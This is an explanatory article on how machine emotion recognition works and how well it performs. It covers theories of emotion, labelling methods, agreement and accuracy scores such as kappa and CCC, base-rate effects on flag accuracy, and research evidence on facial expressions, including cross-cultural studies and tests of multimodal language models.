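# Machine emotion recognition: how well it works, how it can be misused and how it is regulated

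## What emotion recognition measures and how its accuracy is judged

Machine emotion recognition is the use of software to infer a person's emotion from signals that another person or a sensor can observe, such as the face, the voice, the pulse or the wording of a message. It is part of affective computing, a field named after Rosalind Picard's *Affective Computing* (1995), an MIT Media Laboratory technical report. Picard defined the term as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Affect is feeling in the broad sense, so the field covers moods and states such as tension or calm as well as emotions. European Union law defines emotion recognition more narrowly than the everyday sense used here.

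A piano-teaching program that infers a student is distressed could slow down and offer encouragement. Picard gave this example, reasoning that frustration usually comes before quitting and that a good teacher steps in at that moment. A sales program could use the same inference to hold back an expensive offer until the customer is too upset to weigh it. Both programs could use the same sensor and model, and differ only in how they respond to the output. Emotion recognition is therefore a dual-use capability, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends with little or no technical change. Better accuracy would not prevent misuse, because it helps the seller as well as the teacher. Poor accuracy causes a different harm, because people may be treated as distressed, angry or bored when they are not. Both the benefits and the harms depend a good deal on what the output means and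 how often it is right.

### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

*Context Reconsidered*, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett (2022), uses the example of a cropped photograph of a woman with furrowed brows, eyes pinched tight and a wide-open mouth. She looks terrified. The full picture shows the tennis player Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 U.S. Open. Software that labelled the cropped version "fear" would be wrong about how Williams felt, even though it would agree with a viewer who saw terror in her face.

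Felt emotion is what a person experiences, expressed emotion is what the person shows, and perceived emotion is what observers think they see. People don't always show what they feel, as when a clerk smiles at a rude customer, and observers can misread what people do show. Williams showed what she felt, but a viewer who doesn't know the context misreads it. In 1995, Picard distinguished emotional expression from emotional state and thought there was evidence that machines could begin to identify both.

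Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, measured part of this gap. They collected 7,200 social media posts with images from 1,101 authors, who reported the emotion that an event had caused in them and the emotion they had put into the post about it. For 1,440 of the posts, three readers each tried to reconstruct the author's answers. The researchers scored the match with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed emotions and wrongly assigned ones. Readers matched one another at 0.57 on average but matched the author at only 0.47. On joy, they matched one another at 0.82 and the author at 0.58. Taking a majority vote of the three readers barely improved the average match with the author, raising it to 0.48. These scores compare what readers perceived with what authors said they had expressed, which is itself a step removed from what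 the authors felt.

Many systems sort emotions into categories, most often anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, though GoEmotions, a widely used dataset of Reddit comments, has 27. Others rate the person's state on two scales, valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how energized the person is), which some researchers call activation. *Team RAS in 10th ABAW Competition* (2026) describes a typical dataset for this second approach, in which every video frame is labelled with valence and arousal values between −1 and 1.

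Scores for pleasantness and activation may fail to separate fear from anger, since both are unpleasant and highly activated, even though a frightened customer and a furious one call for different responses. Categories separate the two but handle mixtures and faint states badly, and the usual six leave out distress, boredom and confusion, which teachers and employers tend to ask about. The meaning of a label also varies between datasets, so "fear" in a product's output means whatever the people who built its training data counted as fear. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), a study of how far emotion labels are equivalent across text datasets, cautions that a prediction describes a model's response under one particular annotation scheme.

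### Theories of emotion

Psychologists disagree about what an emotion is, and the answer partly determines how much even a perfect instrument could detect from a face or a voice.

The psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues proposed that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise are basic emotions, meaning that they evolved, are shared by all people and each have their own pattern in the face and body. In 1978 Ekman and Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, which describes an expression as a set of action units, single visible movements such as a lowered brow (unit 4) or a pulled lip corner (unit 12). Supporters of the basic-emotion approach allow for variation. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) explains that, in their view, each emotion has a prototype, such as furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips for anger, and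 real instances vary around it. When an angry person smiles, supporters attribute the smile to something separate from the anger, such as a social rule about what one may show or a deliberate effort to hide the anger. They still expect each prototype to be distinctive enough to identify its emotion.

The approach appeals to engineers because it supplies a short list of answers and a fixed link between each answer and something a camera can detect. Microsoft described the emotions on its Emotion API's list as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions", as quoted by Barrett and colleagues in 2019.

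Appraisal theorists explain emotions by how a person evaluates what is happening. In the psychologist Klaus Scherer's version, an event sets off a series of checks on whether it is new, whether it affects the person's goals and whether the person can cope with it. The results together produce the emotion. The same dismissal letter may therefore cause panic in one person and relief in another. On this account, facial movements follow the checks as they unfold, so different sequences of checks could produce different expressions of the same emotion. For this reason, the *Supplemental Material* (2019) to the review by Barrett and colleagues places the theory midway between its rivals. It adds that experimenters have not explored most of this possible variation.

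Barrett's theory of constructed emotion goes furthest. *EmoNet-Face* (2025), a benchmark for facial emotion recognition, explains in an appendix that, under this theory, the brain builds each emotion by using concepts learned from a culture to interpret signals from the body, which are felt as pleasant or unpleasant and as calm or activated. In this theory, anger has no fixed brain circuit or standard facial expression. An angry person may scowl, laugh or go blank, depending on what serves their purpose at the time, and a scowl may also mean concentration. The theory predicts this variation, whereas basic-emotion theorists have to explain it as interference.

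The dispute is about both the source and the size of the variation, and it is hard to settle because a theorist can explain almost any facial expression by adding enough display rules. *AnnoSense* (2025), a framework for collecting emotion data from wearable sensors, treats the lack of consensus as a serious problem for builders, who must choose a labelling scheme before collecting data. People who only want to use a system can set part of the dispute aside. If people learn to hide anger at the office, a camera will miss it whether or not anger has a pure underlying expression. Users need to know how often the signal and the emotional state occur together in the setting where the system will run.

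### From signal to label

Systems that read faces, voices, bodies and text follow the same steps. A sensor or program first captures a signal, which may be video, sound, typed words or one of the bodily measures listed in *AnnoSense*, such as heart rate, skin conductance or the electrical activity of the brain. Software then reduces the signal to features, which are numbers such as the distance between the lip corners or the pitch of the voice, and a model maps these features to a label or to a value for valence and arousal. In recent systems, a neural network does both steps and learns its own features. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026), for instance, retrained the last three layers of WavLM, a network that already encoded general properties of speech, on emotional speech and added one output for activation and another for valence.

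During training, the model produces an answer for each of many thousands of examples. A formula scores how far each answer is from the example's label, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The person's feeling enters this process only through the label. Whoever sets the labels therefore decides what the system will learn to predict, and there are three main ways to set them.

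Researchers can ask actors or volunteers to pose expressions and use each instruction as the label, so a face made in response to "look angry" is labelled "anger". This gives clean and balanced data. But *Faking It Isn't Making It* points out that no inner emotion produced the pose, so there is no emotion to compare it with. Posed pictures can show whether viewers share an idea of what anger looks like, but not whether angry people look that way.

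Annotators can decide an example's emotion label by voting. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a study of ambiguous labels, describes how this works in two of the best-known datasets. In MSP-Podcast, a corpus of podcast speech, at least five people rate each clip for the emotion they perceive. In GoEmotions, three to five people labelled each comment, and two more joined in when no two of them had chosen the same emotion. Raters could also leave a comment unlabelled if they found it too difficult. *SHALA-LLM* leaves out examples with fewer than three valid answers, which is a sensible way to get stable data but also excludes some of the hardest cases from the test.

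The answer format also affects how much people agree. In many studies of faces, participants choose from a short list of emotion words. Barrett notes that they then cannot answer "confusion" or "gastric discomfort", and that such lists make answers more uniform within and across studies.

The remaining way is to ask the person. Picard's *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion* describes two ways a computer can learn of a user's emotion, self-report and sensing expressions as they occur. Self-report comes closest to felt emotion, but it is slow and expensive to collect. El-Tawil and colleagues knew of only two audio datasets in which speakers had rated their own valence and activation.

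To test what a system learns from observers' ratings, researchers trained models on such ratings from MSP-Podcast and ran them on MuSE, a set of unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own state straight after talking. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On activation, the speech model scored 0.48 against the ratings of MuSE's observers and 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. On valence, the models scored between 0.26 and 0.32 against the speakers' own ratings.

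Those low scores look less like a fault in the models given how poorly observers' ratings matched the speakers' own. In MuSE, agreement between the two was −0.04 for activation and 0.30 for valence. The models had learned to roughly reproduce observers' judgments, and observers could not hear how activated the speakers felt. More data of the same kind, or a larger network, would bring such a model's predictions closer to observers' ratings, but not necessarily closer to what the speakers felt.

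Self-reports may themselves be noisy. *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (2025) cites a comparison of labels based on the intended effect of a stimulus, outside observers' ratings and participants' own ratings, in which the participants' own labels were the hardest to predict. The suggested explanation was that people add uncertainty when they interpret their own feelings. The timing of self-reports also matters. In IEMOCAP, the other dataset that El-Tawil and colleagues used, actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which made them partly observers of themselves. Their agreement with outside observers was far higher there, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence.

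Noise in the self-reports cannot be the full explanation, however. When El-Tawil and colleagues picked out the passages that mattered most to the speaker, one language model's valence estimates agreed with the self-reports at about 0.8 on MuSE, so the self-reports in those passages must have contained more than noise. The exact figure needs some caution, because the same model had also judged which passages mattered and the researchers checked only a tenth of its judgements by hand. It is more likely that feeling shows in speech on some occasions and stays hidden on others, and that a user cannot tell from observers' labels which kind of occasion it is.

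### Four criteria for an inference

Psychologists call inferring anger from a scowl a reverse inference. It requires knowing how likely a scowling person is to be angry, written p(anger | scowl). Experiments more often measure how likely an angry person is to scowl, p(scowl | anger), and the two probabilities can differ greatly.

Barrett and colleagues set four criteria that a facial configuration must meet before anyone should treat it as revealing an emotion, and they found the evidence on faces inadequate. The criteria apply just as well to tone of voice or a racing pulse.

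Reliability is how often the signal appears when the emotion is present. Following earlier work, the review counts a rate of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. Beating chance is a low standard, because a signal can occur more often than chance predicts and still be absent most of the time.

Specificity is how often the signal is absent when the emotion is absent. If a man scowls throughout an experiment, his scowl is perfectly reliable, because it is there every time he is angry, but it doesn't help anyone tell when he is angry. A scowl indicates anger only if it doesn't also occur regularly with confusion, concentration or indigestion.

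Generalisability is the extent to which reliability and specificity hold across different studies, people and circumstances. A result from students in a laboratory may not hold in a call centre or a small, remote community.

Validity means that the person really is in the state that the signal supposedly shows. A signal could meet the other three criteria and still not be valid if every study had used the same mistaken stand-in for the emotion. Barrett and colleagues want a strong link to other measures of emotion, preferably objective ones that don't depend on anyone's opinion. This demand is severe and hard to reconcile with the theory of constructed emotion. If no emotion has a fixed pattern in the body or the brain, it is unclear which objective measure could confirm that someone is angry.

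Dataset builders often rely on agreement among raters instead of testing whether their labels are valid. According to *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, the standard databases of faces count an expression as angry if most people call it angry, with little evidence that such labels predict what the person pictured will do. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), an audit of social measures that researchers derive from text, found that the creators of the GoEmotions dataset reported how well raters agreed, but did not test the labels against real-world criteria outside the dataset or check that the labels were distinct from a comment's topic, style or length.

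### Scores for agreement and accuracy

Raters will sometimes agree by luck, especially when one label is very common. Measures of annotator agreement correct for that. The usual form is kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. If raters agree on 80% of clips and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. Fleiss' kappa is used for more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, allows for missing ratings. Kappa for emotion labels is often moderate. For the dialogue dataset in *Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (2026), Fleiss' kappa was 0.53 overall and only 0.23 for disgust.

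These figures measure agreement among raters, who can agree closely and still all be wrong about what the person felt. Comparing their labels with the person's own is more informative. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service chats, found an average Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.21 between participants' own labels and those of outside annotators.

The obvious score for systems that output categories is accuracy, the share of all answers that match the label. Accuracy overstates how well a system works when one class dominates. If 90% of clips are neutral, a program that always answers "neutral" is 90% accurate without detecting any emotion. Researchers therefore often report class-averaged recall, usually called unweighted accuracy in work on speech. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) describes it as the most common measure in that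 area.

$$\text{class-averaged recall} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{examples of class } k \text{ that the system labels } k}{\text{all examples of class } k}$$

$K$ is the number of classes. The program that always answers "neutral" gets 1 for the neutral clips and 0 for the rest. With two classes, this averages to 0.5, no better than guessing. But the score counts a rare class as much as a common one, so it doesn't reflect how rare an emotion is where the system will run.

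Valence and arousal are continuous, and for them the standard score is the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC. *OpenAHBU* (2026), a toolkit for analysing facial behaviour, uses a formula equivalent to this one:

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, L)}{(\bar{Y} - \bar{L})^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Var}(L)}$$

$Y$ stands for the system's predictions and $L$ for the labels, and a bar marks a mean. $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance, the square of the standard deviation (how widely the values spread). $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance, the ordinary correlation between predictions and labels multiplied by both standard deviations. The score ranges from −1 for complete discordance to 1 for perfect agreement (*Mamba-VA*, 2025).

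CCC is stricter than correlation because it also falls when the predictions have the wrong average or spread. If predictions and labels have a correlation of 1 and both have a standard deviation of 0.2, but every prediction is 0.2 too high, CCC is 0.08 / 0.12, or 0.67. If the correlation is still 1 and the average is right, but the predictions vary only half as much as the labels, CCC is 0.8, so a system whose predictions stay too close to the middle rightly scores lower.

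Competitions usually average the CCC for valence with the CCC for arousal, which can hide a large gap between the two. One video-based model in *Team RAS in 10th ABAW Competition* averaged 0.40, with 0.55 for arousal and 0.25 for valence. Someone who wanted to know whether a person was happy or miserable would care mainly about the 0.25. Because $L$ in the formula is the label, a CCC of 0.6 against annotators' ratings measures agreement with the annotators.

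### A worked example with base rates

To work out how often a particular flag is right, a user needs the base rate in addition to these scores. The base rate is the share of people who are in the state being detected. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a company monitors 1,000 workers for anger, and 5% of them, or 50 people, are angry at any given moment. The system flags everyone who shows a signal that appears in 30% of the angry workers and 10% of the others, so the signal's reliability is 30% and its specificity is 90%. The system correctly flags 15 of the angry workers and misses the other 35. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 workers who are not angry, so 15 of its 110 flags, or 13.6%, are correct.

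The usual scores would give the company little warning. The system's accuracy is 87%, because it classifies 15 angry workers and 855 others correctly, but a system that never flagged anybody would be 95% accurate. Class-averaged recall is more informative. It is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing, but it would stay at 0.60 even if anger were ten times as common or as rare.

With $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for reliability and $s$ for specificity, the chance that a flag is right is:

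$$p(\text{angry} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + (1 - s)(1 - b)}$$

Keeping the system exactly as it is and changing only how many workers are angry gives these results:

| Share of workers who are angry | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 99 | 2.9% |
| 5% | 15 | 95 | 13.6% |
| 20% | 60 | 80 | 42.9% |
| 50% | 150 | 50 | 75.0% |

The bottom row is closer to the conditions of a laboratory test than to those of an office. Researchers often balance their data so that each emotion appears equally often, as Bagdon and colleagues did with 1,200 posts for each of six emotions. A developer who tests software on equal numbers of angry and calm faces can truthfully report that three in four of its anger flags are right. In an office where 5% of faces are angry, about six in seven of the same software's anger flags will be wrong.

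The example's made-up reliability of 30% is, if anything, too high for faces. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, who showed the expected facial configuration during the emotion 22% of the time on average. At 22%, the example gives 11 correct flags and 95 false ones, so about one flag in ten is right.

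Raising either reliability or specificity makes a system's flags more accurate, but not equally. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 workers are angry, and the system has 30% reliability and 90% specificity. If the developer triples reliability to 90%, the system finds 45 of the angry workers but still wrongly flags 95 others, so only 32% of its flags are right. If the developer instead leaves reliability at 30% and raises specificity to 99%, false flags fall to nine or ten and about 61% of flags are right. When an emotion is rare, most errors come from the many people who do not have it, so a buyer should ask about false alarms before asking how many cases the system catches.

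How much this matters depends on how the flag is used. If the system flagged distress instead of anger, with the same numbers, 95 people would be flagged wrongly. Offering them a break they did not need would do little harm, but a note in their personnel files would leave them with a false record. A seller who times offers by the flag does not have to be right about any single customer. Flagged customers are still 2.7 times as likely to be distressed as customers in general, and over a million customers that difference could be worth money, even if the flag is too weak to justify a conclusion about any one of them.

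## Reading emotion from faces

Software that reads emotion from faces first uses a detector, usually a neural network, to find the face in an image. In video, a tracking program then follows the face from frame to frame. The software aligns the face by finding landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, rotating and scaling the image until they are in standard positions, and cropping out everything but the face. *SRE-FER* (2026), a method for telling similar expressions apart, uses aligned faces of 224 by 224 pixels. With aligned faces, the later stages don't have to learn that a tilted smile is still a smile. But cropping also removes context that can help explain an expression, such as the tennis court in a photo of Serena Williams just after a win.

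Some systems next measure facial movements called action units. Unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls the lip corners. Together they make a Duchenne smile, which many psychologists have taken as a sign of genuine happiness. One published combination for anger is a lowered brow (unit 4), raised upper lids (5), tightened lids (7) and tightened lips (23). The units describe only movement, so a coder can record unit 4 without deciding whether the person is angry, concentrating or looking into the sun.

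Trained people do this coding slowly, frame by frame, and agreement between experts on single units approaches a reliability of 0.80. Software is much faster. According to Barrett and colleagues, it agrees with expert coders more than 90% of the time when faces are posed, well lit, unobstructed and seen from the front, and about 99% of the time when the training and test pictures also come from the same database. Everyday pictures are harder, and in a 2017 contest, 38 algorithms trained on a million images scored below 83% on accuracy and below 0.65 on F1. Those figures are old, and Barrett and colleagues expected the software to improve.

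Many systems skip action units and predict emotions directly from pixels. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) describes one such network. It takes six frames a second and turns each face into 1,024 numbers that describe its visible features. Two more layers, which have a form of memory, combine up to a second of these frames so that the network can tell a brief grimace from the start of a laugh. The last layer predicts perceived emotion. It gives 30 numbers, one for each label, and each number is the predicted share of human raters who would apply that label to the face.

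That network can give a face several labels at once. A system that must choose one emotion from a list usually ends with a softmax function instead:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the network's raw score for emotion $k$ and $K$ is the number of emotions on the list. The resulting values always add up to 1, so if the list has no entry for confusion, the system still has to divide that total among anger, fear, sadness and the other listed emotions when it processes a confused face. It may do so with high apparent confidence. A system that estimates valence and arousal outputs two numbers instead, one for each scale.

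### Posed and natural images

Developers train and test these systems on two kinds of pictures. In posed datasets, people make expressions on request in front of a laboratory camera. CK+, one of the nine datasets in *OpenAHBU*, has 593 sequences from 123 people, each running from a neutral face to the peak of the expression. "In the wild" datasets use pictures for which nobody controlled the lighting, the angle or the person. RAF-DB has nearly 30,000 faces from the internet. *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that AffectNet has more than a million images, of which 420,299 have labels.

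Face datasets described as "in the wild" can still contain posed expressions. The images in ExpW came from Google searches that paired emotion words with occupations, something like "angry waiter", and FER-2013 also came from searches for emotion words. Such searches favour pictures that somebody has already captioned with an emotion, many of which may be stock photographs. SFEW consists of frames from films, where the actors are posing too. These datasets can test whether software copes with shadows, odd angles and tiny faces (some in ExpW are only 23 pixels wide), but not whether it can tell how an unposed person feels.

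Accuracy on natural images varies a lot between datasets. *ExpressNet-MoE*, a network released in October 2025, reached 84.29% on RAF-DB but 64.66% on FER-2013, though the best systems do better on both.

The way a test is set up can also make a system look better than it is. Because some expressions are much more common in RAF-DB than others, *SRE-FER* reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the separate emotions, as well as accuracy. On FERPlus, a relabelled version of FER-2013, the usual test leaves out pictures that most raters marked as unknown or as not a face. *OpenAHBU* kept 87,305 of ExpW's 91,793 pictures (about 95%) after preprocessing. A system used in a shop or a classroom can't leave out difficult pictures in the same way, unless its maker lets it give no answer.

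Blends of emotion remain a small part of this work. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a systematic review, lists the RAF-CE dataset, which covers 14 compound emotions and 32 action units but has only 4,549 images.

### How often the expected expression appears

High scores on any of these datasets would not show how often angry people scowl. The main reference on this question is still the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues. Its five authors examined more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. For spontaneous expressions, they relied on a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 37 articles in which people saw or experienced something meant to provoke an emotion while researchers recorded their faces.

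People did not often make the expected movements, though they made them more often than chance would predict for every emotion except fear. In the larger version of the analysis, the average was 22%, as mentioned earlier, and the figures for single emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. The correlation between how strongly a face showed the expected configuration and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.06 to 0.45.

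Published estimates of how often people scowl when angry differ. Barrett put the figure at about 25% in the association's release. *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, an essay reposted on Pocket, gives about 35%, which includes people who made only some of the movements of a scowl. Both figures count as weak reliability on the review's scale.

The review's evidence on happiness includes two field studies in which researchers filmed judo fighters who had just won a match, when most were almost certainly pleased. Only 8 of 55 winners made a Duchenne smile in the first study, and 25 of 119 in the second. All eight in the first study smiled while interacting with somebody, and contact with an audience predicted the smiles better than the fighters' own reports of happiness did. The counts leave out other kinds of smile, so some of the remaining winners may also have looked happy. The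 findings suggest that the Duchenne smile is at least partly a message to other people.

People can also make a Duchenne smile deliberately when they aren't happy. Few studies report how often people show an expression without feeling the emotion associated with it. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the software, because false alarms matter most when an emotion is rare.

People match the textbook expressions much better when they pose on request. The review cites one study of students in Canada and Gabon and another of students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States. Their poses of anger, fear and surprise matched the textbook expressions moderately to strongly. So people in quite different places share ideas about what an angry face looks like, and a system trained on posed faces learns those ideas.

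The meta-analysis has since been expanded and disputed. *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) found that full expressions accompanied the emotion in about 13% of cases, or 23% when partial expressions were counted. The correlation between the intensity of the feeling and of the expression was 0.30. The paper concluded that the six emotions do not reliably come with their predicted facial expressions.

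*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the association is about 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in personality and social psychology. It also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols excluded studies of amusement, and studies that follow the same person over time, from their main analysis of happiness. Including them would have strengthened the link.

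I think both readings are defensible. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that people's feelings and facial expressions are connected, which is reasonably of interest to psychologists, but it is a poor basis for judging what one person feels.

If the strength of expressions and the strength of emotions both follow bell curves, someone whose expression is stronger than average has about a 60% chance of also feeling the emotion more strongly than average, compared with 50% from guessing.

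In a newer laboratory study, *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, people on video calls spoke under conditions meant to make them angry, joyful or sad. They reported feeling the intended emotions, but measurements of their faces found no significant difference in anger or sadness between the conditions, or in joy between the joyful and angry conditions. The software may have missed faint expressions, or there may have been little to see. Either way, an employer could not have used it to tell which caller was angry. *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthesis of 49 neuroscience articles which concluded that experience and expression are at least partly separable, with control regions at the front of the brain regulating how much of a feeling shows on the face.

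### Small-scale societies

If evolution gave all humans the same emotional expressions, people with little exposure to Western media should make them too. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in remote cultures during emotional events. The closest was an experiment Ekman published in 1972. He read short emotional stories to members of the Fore, a people of Papua New Guinea, and asked them to show how their faces would look. Thirty-four American students then watched recordings of nine of the Fore and picked one of six emotion words for each pose.

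| Emotion in the story | Students who chose it |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 73% |
| Sadness | 68% |
| Anger | 51% |
| Disgust | 46% |
| Surprise | 27% |
| Fear | 18% |

Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, so the students did well on happiness and sadness but no better than chance on fear. Nine people is a small sample, and the expressions were posed.

Most other work in such societies has asked people to interpret faces. Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, were shown Ekman's photographs of the Fore in daily life, and their labels matched his no more often than chance would predict. Western textbooks call a wide-eyed, gasping face fear, but the Islanders took it as a threat or as anger. Methods explain part of the disagreement with older studies. Experiments that gave people a list of words to choose from found moderate to strong agreement with the expected labels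 before 2008, and weak to moderate agreement after that. Later studies that let people use their own words did not support the expected labels at all. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* also found little evidence of universal perception among the Hadza, semi-nomadic foragers in northern Tanzania.

These results are better evidence of how people interpret faces than of which expressions people make when they feel an emotion. Trobrianders may read a gasping face as a threat and still gasp when they are frightened. The finding still matters for software because annotators in another place might have labelled the same faces differently.

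### What professional actors do

Asking a student to "look angry" may encourage a stereotyped expression. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) instead used 604 photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, in which actors respond to detailed scenes. In one scene, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche reverses into his motorcycle.

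A group of 839 participants read the scenes without seeing the faces, about 30 scenes each, and rated how far each one evoked 13 emotions. The researchers assigned every scene to its highest-rated emotion. Three experts coded the action units by hand, because the team's certified coders had found that software got certain units systematically wrong. The researchers then scored how well each pose fitted the expected configuration:

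$$m = \frac{2 \times \text{action units that both configurations share}}{\text{total action units in the two configurations}}$$

A perfect match scores 1. If a pose and the expected face each have four active units and share two, the score is 0.5. The median was 0.50 for happiness and 0.44 for both fear and surprise, which the researchers count as moderate. Awe scored 0.63, but only two scenes fell into that category. The other nine emotions, including anger, sadness and disgust, scored below 0.4.

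Actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenes, and about half of all their scowls were in scenes of other emotions. The second figure depends on the mix of scenes, and anger was the largest category, with 128 of the 604. Actors scowled in about 38 of those scenes and in about 38 of the other 476, or roughly 8%. If office workers behaved the same way and 5% of them were angry, then out of 1,000 workers, 15 angry ones and 76 others would scowl, so about one scowl in six would come from an angry worker.

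More intense scenes did not produce more standard faces. Among the 444 most intense scenes, an average of 77% of the expected faces came from the wrong kind of scene, compared with 58% across all the scenes. The researchers suggest that intense scenes may evoke several emotions at once.

The study also measured how much viewers rely on context. Separate groups rated the faces alone, the scenes alone, or each face together with its scene. Ratings of a face in its scene correlated at 0.74 on average with ratings of the scene alone, and at 0.56 with ratings of the face alone. The face influenced the ratings, but the scene influenced them more, so a system that crops out the surroundings discards the more informative source.

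This evidence has limits. The actors were performing, so nobody can say what they felt, and a still photograph leaves out movement. Readers also supplied the emotion for each scene, so if an actor played a rejected lover as grieving where most readers expected anger, the analysis would count that as a mismatch. Still, the study shows that even skilled performers who are trying to be understood don't use the same facial expression every time they portray an emotion.

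### The case for shared expressions

Defenders of the Darwinian tradition think critics have been attacking an oversimplified version of their theory. Replying with Ekman to an earlier press article by Barrett, the psychologist Dacher Keltner argued that Darwin claimed universality only for a specific set of facial expressions he had studied. Keltner has also written, in a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. On this view, finding few textbook scowls when people are angry is only weak evidence against the theory.

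Cowen, Brooks and colleagues argue that researchers have looked for too few expressions. They say the six classic emotions capture less than a third of the systematic variation in how people respond to emotional events and expressions. If faces also show awe, amusement, interest and awkwardness through many small movements, checking for six fixed configurations will underestimate how much a face reveals.

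*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* is the largest study on this side and looked at faces in everyday settings. Cowen and Keltner (2020) and four Google researchers analysed 6 million public videos from 144 countries. One neural network labelled the facial expressions, and others identified the context, such as a wedding, a sporting event or a fireworks display. The researchers then calculated which expressions went with which contexts in each of 12 world regions.

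*Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes two analyses, each of 3 million videos. The first used phone uploads, which are more likely to show natural behaviour, and took the context from both the pictures and the text. The network identifying the context might have recognised a party partly by its smiling guests, so the second analysis took the context from titles and descriptions alone. It gave similar results. Expressions that people associate with amusement appeared more often in videos of practical jokes, those associated with awe in videos of fireworks, and those associated with triumph in videos of sport. About 70% of these associations between expression and context held across regions.

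Keltner told Yasmin Anwar of UC Berkeley that the result supports Darwin's view that facial expression of emotion is universal. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each culture invents its expressions from scratch. But the 70% refers to associations between expressions and contexts, not to how often people make the expected face or how accurately one face can be read. An expression can be distinctly more common at weddings around the world and still be absent from most faces at any given wedding. The researchers also didn't ask the people in the videos how they felt, and someone who smiles for the camera at a wedding may be miserable.

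In a 2024 study by Cowen and colleagues, participants, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, watched short videos of subjects such as births, accidents, pets and pranks while a webcam filmed them, and chose from 34 emotions to describe their reactions. The study collected 45,231 recordings of responses to 2,185 videos. The researchers then tried to use the faces of each video's viewers in a country to predict the average feeling the video had produced there.

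| Faces used for the prediction | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| One viewer | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Average of many viewers | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Average of many, model trained in the other country | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| The same, after adjusting for intensity | 0.61 | 0.67 |

All the figures are correlations between predicted and reported feelings. The gap between the first two rows goes a long way towards explaining why the two camps disagree. Individual reactions vary so much that one American's face captured only 14.5% of the relevant variation in how Americans as a group reacted. Averaging cancels out the individual differences. If one viewer captures a share $v$, then $n$ viewers together capture:

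$$v_n = \frac{n\,v}{1 + (n-1)\,v}$$

Ten American viewers would capture about 63%. In Japan, where one viewer captured 3.1%, ten would capture about 24%. A film studio could therefore learn a good deal about whether a scene is funny from a test audience's faces, but a manager would learn much less about how one employee feels from that employee's face alone.

The study didn't establish how accurately a face shows what a person feels, because nobody knows how consistent the self-reports were. Most of what expressions explained about reported feelings was specific to the individual, so a face gives some information beyond what the video would make anyone feel. But the study told participants to use their faces expressively, after people in pilot versions said they had suppressed their reactions. People in workplaces and shops get no such instruction. Cowen and colleagues write that their findings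 do not support the idea that facial movements are diagnostic of emotional states.

### Multimodal language models and the eyes test

A multimodal language model can read emotion from faces without a purpose-built network. The user uploads a picture or a clip and asks what the person seems to feel. *MME-Emotion* (2025) tested 20 such models on eight kinds of emotional task. Their scores differed clearly between laboratory recordings and recordings from natural settings, so a single overall score would hide that difference. More kinds of input did not reliably help. Models that took sound, images and text often did worse, while several that used only images and text were competitive. *MME-Emotion* suggests that the cues sometimes conflict and that the models combine them badly. The models all date from August 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

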